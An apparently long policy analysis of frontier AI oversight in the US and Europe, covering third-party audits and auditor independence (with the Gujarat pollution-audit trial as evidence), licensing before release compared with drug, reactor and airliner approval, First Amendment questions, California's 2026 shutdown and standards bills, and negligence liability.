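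A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to companies that break their safety plans or hide incidents. They match New York's, although METR likened them to California's in its comparison. A bad audit result carries no penalty itself, but it would help the attorney general start a case about the breach. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Companies therefore have a strong reason to prefer a mild report.

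Such an audit could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on what OpenAI had meant by its framework. An auditor could have read earlier drafts of the framework, asked the people who wrote it what they meant, and reported whether the company's account was true.

The answer would have come late, though. OpenAI released that model in February 2026 and at least two more generations by September, so a yearly audit might find a broken promise only after the company had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend adding automated monitoring, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, but Illinois requires neither. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

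### External evaluators in Europe and voluntary audits in California

The European Code of Practice comes closer to an audit of substance because it requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models, both before release and as part of monitoring afterwards. Under the Code's safety chapter, evaluators who monitor a released model get free access to its most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the safeguards normally hide. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

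The Code has two large exceptions. A company can skip the external evaluation if its new model is as safe, or nearly as safe, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Brundage and colleagues think the shortage of evaluators may limit the requirement in practice. Illinois makes no exception for a company that can't find an auditor.

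California's two acts, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, concern the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of the first, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organisation". The title is for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. The agency will consider an applicant's staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest, and must write procedures for suspending or removing a designated organisation. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, so two organisations could reach different conclusions about the same model.

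The act expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A developer might still volunteer for an audit to reassure customers or to have evidence for court, where the audit would be relevant but not decisive. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that California is "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". That description is generous, because the act does not require any model to be assessed.

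The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses an earlier draft from June, under which a seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final act has no commission and leaves the criteria for verification organisations to the Government Operations Agency, which must seek advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

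AB 1405, the second act, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that an AI developer needs in order to comply with state law. Registration is compulsory for the auditors, but the act does not oblige any developer to hire one. Its independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

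- auditors may not examine systems or controls that they designed or ran themselves;
- nobody may discuss a job with the company while auditing it;
- a former employee of the company must wait 12 months before auditing work in which they had a material role.

The 2025 draft also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators removed that rule. Accountants and accounting firms with a California licence can follow their own profession's standards instead. The agency can remove other auditors from the register for misconduct and refer them to the attorney general.

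| Law | Must a developer accept outside checks? | What the outsider examines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | Compliance with the plan and related duties | 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed the Code, with exceptions | The model | 2025 |
| California SB 813 | No | The risks of an AI system | Designation rules due by January 2028 |
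| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | 2029 |

AB 1405 may still affect the Illinois audits. A developer based in California will probably use one safety plan for both states, and an audit of how it complies with that plan could also count as an audit of the controls SB 53 requires. If so, its Illinois auditor would have to register in California and follow the stricter independence rules from 2029.

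### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Legislators have repeatedly proposed mandatory audits and then removed them. In 2025 California's legislature cut audit requirements from SB 53 and at least three other AI bills, two on companion chatbots and one on bias in health care. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also sought an audit requirement in New York. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes its removal to negotiations heavily influenced by industry, though the requirement was already gone from the bill that passed in June 2025.

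Supporters of audits argue that state governments lack the staff and expertise to do the checking themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, adds that compulsory audits stop companies from gaining an advantage by skimping on safety. Audits also leave a record of whether a company took reasonable care, which a court may need later.

The usual argument against independent audits is that there is nobody to do them and no agreed way of doing them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill that would have begun to regulate auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and asked for certified auditors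 who would face consequences for negligence or misconduct. Asking for certified auditors while opposing the bill was not quite contradictory, because its early version required auditors to follow generally accepted industry best practices, and few existed. But a legislature that waited for the profession to mature before regulating or requiring audits could wait a very long time.

Independent evaluators are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body. Eight evaluation organisations formed a forum in December 2025 to develop common standards, but have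 published only an initial statement.

A few hundred people may still be enough for what Illinois requires, because the law covers eight companies or fewer and auditors would mostly check each company against its own plan. Ordinary security auditors already check whether companies follow documented procedures, and some leading developers hire them. They could do much of the work alongside a few AI safety specialists. Brundage and colleagues think third parties could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest. The shortage is therefore a much better argument against requiring audits of the plans' substance than against the Illinois law.

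The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, and that a guaranteed market will attract people to the field. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, made a similar argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Demand will probably produce more auditors, but they may not be good. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any or assigning an official to write them. The NYU centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

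California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its register may not open until a year later. In the first year, developers in Illinois will therefore be choosing among auditors that no state has vetted.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years, for a total of $12 million. If an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%, writing it would cost the auditor an expected $6 million.

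The risk of exposure pulls the other way. A false report pays if

*q* × *V* > *p* × *D*

where *q* is the added chance that an honest report would lose the contract, *V* is the value of the future work, *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report and *D* is what exposure would cost the auditor. With a 5% chance of exposure, *D* would have to exceed $120 million to make honesty the better choice financially. A small evaluation firm could not lose that much. If a second auditor checked the work often enough to raise the chance of exposure to 50%, a loss of just over $12 million would be enough.

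Illinois forbids a company to pay an auditor more for a favorable result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the following year. The pressure to please the client may be unusually strong in AI, because an auditor has only about eight possible clients and cannot easily replace one it loses. Evaluators also need access to future models, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may avoid findings that could put that access at risk.

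### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing who pays makes auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the plants with the highest potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollution.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Auditors and plants told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings.

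Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly placed half of the plants in each region under a new system. The others kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random;
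- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would not look suspicious. Misreporting was worse for particulate pollution, where 59% of plants broke the limit but the standard audits cited only 7%, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news report on the trial.

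False passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that auditors had misreported because of how the plants hired and paid them, not simply because the old market attracted dishonest people. The plants then reduced their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

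Illinois has chosen a system close to Gujarat's old one. Companies will select and pay their own auditors. Illinois lacks even the recertification and three-year limit that failed to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Illinois's ban on tying the fee to the result is useful, but auditors would still fear losing a client.

The Gujarat trial is an imperfect guide to AI audits. An independent agency could repeat a pollution reading and compare the two numbers, but whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its plan is a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors might disagree. Rewarding auditors for accuracy would therefore be harder. Random assignment also needs several competent auditors to choose from. On the other hand, the Illinois auditors will sign reports that the public can read at least in part, and a scandal at a famous AI company would hurt them far more than a false reading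 at a dye factory would have hurt an auditor in Gujarat.

The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed, though they found some separate evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The plants probably cleaned up because Gujarat's regulator often punished those it had evidence against, and could close them down. In Illinois, a more honest audit would lead to a penalty only if the attorney general brought a case.

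A state could still copy much of the Gujarat system cheaply. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and legislators could extend that fee to pay for audits and let the state assign the auditors. Because there are so few large developers, the state could afford to have a second team recheck part of every audit. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers and the businesses that use the models, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. Anthropic, which supported the Illinois bill, proposed in June 2026 that governments provide or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any single developer.

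### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private organisations a much larger role than auditing. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The government would decide what result it wants, and each regulator would write its own rules for achieving it and enforce them on the companies that choose it.

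For example, a government might require a model's safeguards against biological weapons to stop expert testers in at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts. One private regulator might require its clients to filter every answer, while another might monitor users' accounts and run surprise tests every month. A developer would pick whichever regulator suited it. The government would then test the models under each regulator, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the target.

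Hadfield and Clark argue that this would avoid the weaknesses of both government rules and self-regulation. Officials would not need to keep up with every technical change, since competing regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper methods. Elected governments would still decide how much safety to require, whereas a safety plan mandate leaves that decision to the company.

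But a developer would choose and pay its regulator, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Competition could therefore reward leniency as easily as good methods, unless the government measured results well enough to catch a lenient regulator. Results are fairly easy to measure for harms such as car accidents, which happen often. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, so the government would have to rely on substitutes such as the test of safeguards. The proposal reduces the expertise a government needs, but it would still need its own experts to run those tests.

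Brundage and colleagues suggest a more modest structure, based on the non-profit body that a 2002 law created to oversee auditors of US public companies. This "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would not solve the conflict over payment, but auditors would risk more by issuing a false report.

California's SB 813 has adopted one part of the Hadfield and Clark proposal. The state will designate private organisations that choose their own methods, but it will not set the result they must achieve or require any developer to use them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal discussion draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year.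 The organisation would check compliance and assess whether the developer's safety plan and safeguards were adequate. A federal centre would review the results, refer cases to the attorney general, and suspend or revoke the licences of organisations that broke the rules.

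## Licensing and approval before release

Under a licensing law, a developer could not release a model until a public authority approved it. In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor who finds that a developer broke its safety plan can report the violation, but the model stays on sale. The United States requires prior approval for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, and some members of Congress want to require it for advanced AI.

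### Who has to prove what

Under California's SB 53, a developer may release any model, and the state has to show afterwards that the company broke its plan or misled the public. Licensing instead makes release illegal until the developer shows that the model is safe enough.

This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was with Anthropic's biology tests. A safety plan law lets the company decide what to do then. A licensing authority could have refused permission until it saw better evidence, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

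*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for considering licences. It proposed reserving them for the riskiest AI, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate, and suggested that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. OpenAI has since concluded that its Astra model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so the condition on evidence of harm is much easier to meet now. Whether other regulation is inadequate is still disputed.

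### From training run to release

None of the safety plan laws sets up an approval process, but researchers have sketched several. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes two points at which a developer must stop and get permission, one before a large training run and one before release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with simple notification and adds approval as models become more dangerous. Put together with the standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggest, the process would go roughly like this:

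1. The developer tells the regulator that it plans a training run above a set amount of computing power.
2. It submits a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that British oil platforms need. The case covers the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the risks, the security of the weights and the tests it will run.
3. The regulator questions the case, perhaps with help from outside assessors. It then refuses the run or allows it, possibly on conditions such as better security.
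4. During training, which can take months, the developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model for dangerous abilities.
5. Independent evaluators test the finished model. They look at what harm it could do and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend.
6. The regulator approves the release, refuses it, or asks for more tests, more safeguards or further training.
7. The developer keeps monitoring the model and reports what it learns. The regulator can tighten the conditions or withdraw its approval.

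Suppose evaluators find that a finished model, with its safeguards removed, can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. With the safeguards on, it gives useful help in 3 of 1,000 attempts. The regulator might let the company offer the model through its own website, where staff can watch for misuse and close accounts, but forbid it to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. If someone later discovers a way of wording requests that gets useful help in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the regulator could suspend the approval until the company fixes the problem.

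Suspension works only while the company controls the model. The company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Permission to publish weights is therefore close to permanent, and a regulator ought to demand much stronger evidence before giving it.

A licensing law also needs a way to catch developers who never apply. Belfield suggests that the largest data centres send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use their chips. He also describes a proposal to send random chips a cryptographic puzzle, since a chip that fails to solve it in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. Governments could refuse to let companies outside the scheme accumulate advanced chips. Belfield concedes that these measures would make much less sense if developers no longer needed enormous training runs to make progress. Developers still use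 such runs, but they now also get large gains from computing power used while a model is answering, which a limit on training does not restrict.

### Licensing a company, a training run or a model

A company licence works like a banking licence. The regulator checks the developer's security, staff and procedures, and the developer can then build and release models without seeking approval for each one. This is cheap and quick, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

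Licensing each training run deals with risks that arise before release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone could steal or leak an unreleased model, and that companies use models internally before the public sees them. Regulating at this stage has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before a test flight in the United States, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. But the regulator has to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

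Licensing each model gives the regulator a finished product to test, as with a drug, but no control over what happens before the model is finished. A government could also require approval at an earlier stage, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by requiring permission both to build a reactor and to operate it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

The disclosure statement that Illinois will require is a form of registration. It is a little like a company licence, because a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without one, but it only identifies the company and gives the state agency no grounds for turning away a developer whose model is dangerous. New York's version is also registration.

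### What approval has achieved for drugs and reactors

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The best-known success of this system began in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, where doctors had given out samples. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects when the application arrived, but she could keep the drug off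 the market because the company had to prove that it was safe.

Approval is also slow and expensive. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients. Researchers at Tufts University put the average cost at about $2.6 billion per approved drug, counting failures and the cost of capital, though other estimates are closer to $1 billion. Much of this money pays for research that a careful company would do anyway. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, when Congress also began to require proof that drugs work. Some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless, so patients lost less than the drop suggests.

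Drug regulators have an advantage over anyone judging an AI model, because they can compare thousands of people who take a drug with others who take a placebo. Nobody can run a trial to see how often a model leads to a pandemic. Even with trials, drug regulators can still miss rarer harms. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

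Nuclear regulators have to judge the risk of disasters that are too rare to estimate from past cases. Engineers estimate that risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, many of which they can measure. AI developers have no method as good, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates.

No accident at an American commercial reactor has caused a confirmed radiation death among the public, but getting a reactor approved has been slow and expensive. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for review. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Its first planned plant was cancelled that November because of rising costs, and nobody has built the certified design. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity,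 mostly through air pollution, so a rule that keeps a safe reactor from replacing a coal plant can lead to more deaths. Licensing is only part of the reason that the United States has built so few reactors since the 1980s, and construction overruns and cheap natural gas were also major reasons.

### The 737 MAX and borrowed expertise

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner. It does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf.

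The FAA relied heavily on this arrangement for Boeing's 737 MAX. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was pointing up too steeply. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not understand the change. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after regulators in Europe and China had done so. In a 2021 settlement with federal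 prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA had delegated so much of the technical work that its own staff were badly placed to notice that something was missing, though deception of that kind might have fooled a better-staffed agency too. An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

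The process also had a shortcut that AI regulators may want to copy. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, so much of the plane did not need to meet the newest standards. The European Code of Practice already has a similar exception to its rule on external evaluation. Such exceptions save a lot of work, but someone independent has to check that the new product is similar to the earlier one.

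### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one, and making one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely. Licensing does more good than harm if

*r* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *f* × *B*

where *r* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the regulator stops, *L* is the harm from releasing one, *f* is the share of safe models that it wrongly refuses and *B* is the benefit lost each time it does so.

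Suppose a dangerous release would cause $500 billion of harm, and refusing a safe model would cost the public and the company $5 billion. The regulator stops 90% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones. If one model in 100 is dangerous, licensing prevents an average of $4.5 billion of harm per model reviewed and costs about $1 billion in lost benefits. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, it prevents $450 million of harm and still costs about $1 billion. Licensing breaks even when about one model in 450 is dangerous.

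Nobody knows the true figure, so people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about licensing. Better tests would help whatever the figure is. If the regulator wrongly refused only 5% of safe models, licensing would be worthwhile even if the figure were one in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that a developer would release every dangerous model if nobody stopped it. If companies' own safety plans already held back half of them, licensing would prevent only half as much harm.

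Officials may not weigh the two mistakes equally. When a drug kills people, the public knows which agency approved it, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. This gives a drug regulator a reason to be too cautious. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, protested outside the FDA and helped win faster approvals. AI regulators might instead be too lenient, because the party that loses most from a refusal is a large company with lawyers and lobbyists.

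### Whether anyone can test for safety

Critics of licensing object that officials cannot require models to pass a safety test that does not exist. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that evaluation methods were at an early stage and wanted them to become more standardised, more objective and better at revealing whether a model has a dangerous ability. They also warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy identified the lack of a common standard for testing as a problem, and this is still largely true three years after Anderljung and colleagues wrote.

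A safety case partly avoids the problem of imperfect tests because it does not depend on a single one. The developer can combine test results, evidence about its safeguards, and limits on who may use the model, and the regulator judges the whole argument. Somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and a company making that decision has to rely on the same imperfect tests.

But a company can act on a hunch, while a regulator that refuses permission has to give reasons a court would accept. If the tests are weak, the regulator may approve nearly everything, giving the public false confidence, or refuse models arbitrarily. I would expect the first to happen more often, because so much money would depend on each decision.

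### Delay and the protection of large companies

Mark and Scher think slow federal rulemaking would be one of the largest obstacles to an approval system. Agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, take comments and answer them, and companies can then sue, so a rule about testing could be out of date before it took effect.

The reviews would also take time. Belfield assumed in 2024 that only a few companies would carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year. OpenAI alone released at least three generations of models between February and September 2026. If each had needed a six-month review, OpenAI would have had replacements ready for some models before it could sell them.

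A regulator could save time by starting its review during training, and Congress could set deadlines. Congress would then have to decide what happens when the regulator misses one. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, but a busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. If a missed deadline instead counts as a refusal, an understaffed office can hold up safe models for months.

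Licensing can also protect established companies, which can afford the lawyers and testers that a newcomer cannot. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. A high computing threshold helps more, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for a safety case. The threshold does not address regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues suggest countering capture with independent experts, rotation of officials between roles and a waiting period before a former official can work for a regulated company.

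### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it occurs. A developer could argue that a model is speech and that requiring a licence to release it is a prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, when the government treated it as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal district court agreed with Bernstein that software can be speech. Mark and Scher note that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and that the case does not bind other courts. They conclude that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model and what people write with its help, but not the model's weights.

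They expect a well-drafted approval law to survive even if a court treats models as speech. Congress would need to pass it, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old statute. The law would also need clear procedures for companies to challenge a refusal. A law that stopped researchers from publishing their findings would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

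Courts could still object to where licensing places the burden of proof. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films, partly because exhibitors had to go to court to overturn a ban. The Court held that the censor should have to go to court instead, and quickly. If judges treated a model like a film, they might reject the main feature of licensing, the rule that a developer must prove safety. Later decisions are more lenient towards permits that do not depend on what a speaker says. A regulator could argue that it is judging what a model can do, but developers would reply that this includes what the model says, such as instructions for making a weapon.

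### Which current proposals are licensing

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Is it licensing? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Congress) | Releasing a covered model without taking part in federal testing | Probably not |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Congress) | Superintelligence altogether, and releasing other advanced systems without federal approval | Yes, combined with a ban |
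| California's November 2026 recommendations | Falling below state standards or defying a shutdown order | Not for models, but auditors would need licences |
| AB 1 (California) | Using or releasing a frontier model without assessing its risks | No |
| SB 27 (California) | Exceeding state limits on computing power for AI research | No |
| SB 11 (California) | Developing self-improving AI during a moratorium | No, it is a temporary ban |

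Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Salvador notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed licensing requirements in testimony to the US Senate, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licences in a framework for an AI law.

It is less clear whether the two senators' later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require licensing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply. PYMNTS, citing Axios, reports that developers could not release a model until it met the programme's criteria, which would be licensing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) instead describes the bill as imposing a duty to hand over information, without giving the department formal power to regulate. That reading fits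 better with another part of the bill, which requires the department to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress every year, since it would hardly need to do so if it could already refuse a release.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026 that would ban anyone from building superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees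 of leading AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass. If it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's plan for state standards and shutdown orders

California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency, on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

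This would take away much of the freedom that SB 53 gives companies to decide what is safe enough. It would be licensing only if the resulting law required companies to pass the tests before release. The proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

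The report does recommend licences for the auditors. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies itself, as researchers did with factories in Gujarat. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for licensed private regulators, was one of the report's four expert advisers.

On 7 December, legislators introduced bills based on the report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, which would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. The state would place evaluators inside large developers, defined in the bill as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend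 a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

With evaluators inside the company and the power to suspend a release, California could stop a dangerous model before it reached the public. But the company could go ahead unless an official acted in time, whereas under a licensing law it would have to wait for approval.

SB 27 targets the speed of AI research. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, reducing risk and serving customers. The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research, set a minimum for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state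 would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now considers the risk worth taking because self-improving AI could be less than a year away. He also rejects the argument that the bills would protect the leading developers from competition, since the main restrictions fall on those companies.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but has not committed to everything in the bills. SB 11 would go further by imposing an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package introduced the same day that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. None of these bills has had a vote yet, and a federal law that displaced state rules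 on AI development could block many of their requirements.

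## Liability for harm and compulsory insurance

A licensing authority decides before release whether a model is safe enough, whereas a court acts only when injured people sue the developer for compensation. Every American state already allows such lawsuits under tort law, whether or not it has passed a safety plan act. How careful tort law makes a developer depends on whether the company expects to lose these lawsuits and whether it could pay the compensation.

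### How damages make a company careful

Suppose a model could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and the developer can make the accident less likely by testing more before release.

| Spending on testing | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | $40 million | $40 million |
| $10 million | 1.5% | $15 million | $25 million |
| $30 million | 1% | $10 million | $40 million |

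Spending $10 million is best for the public because it gives the lowest total cost. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey, the Harvard law economist Shavell (2008) explains why both main kinds of liability should lead the company to spend that amount. Under strict liability, the company pays for the testing and for any accident, so it is in its own interest to choose the lowest total. Under negligence, it pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $10 million of testing, the company can avoid the risk of paying damages by spending that much.

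The two rules can lead a company to different decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose the model would earn $12 million before the cost of testing. Under negligence, the company spends $10 million on testing, keeps $2 million and releases the model, while the public bears $15 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would expect to lose $13 million, so it would not release the model. Negligence makes people more careful when they do something risky, but it does not make them do it less often. It also gives a company little reason to invent better precautions, since courts usually compare its conduct with precautions that already exist.

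### What a victim must prove in a negligence case

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury of a kind the law recognises.

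American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a shipping case. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, ruling on the case in 1947, reasoned that the owner was negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

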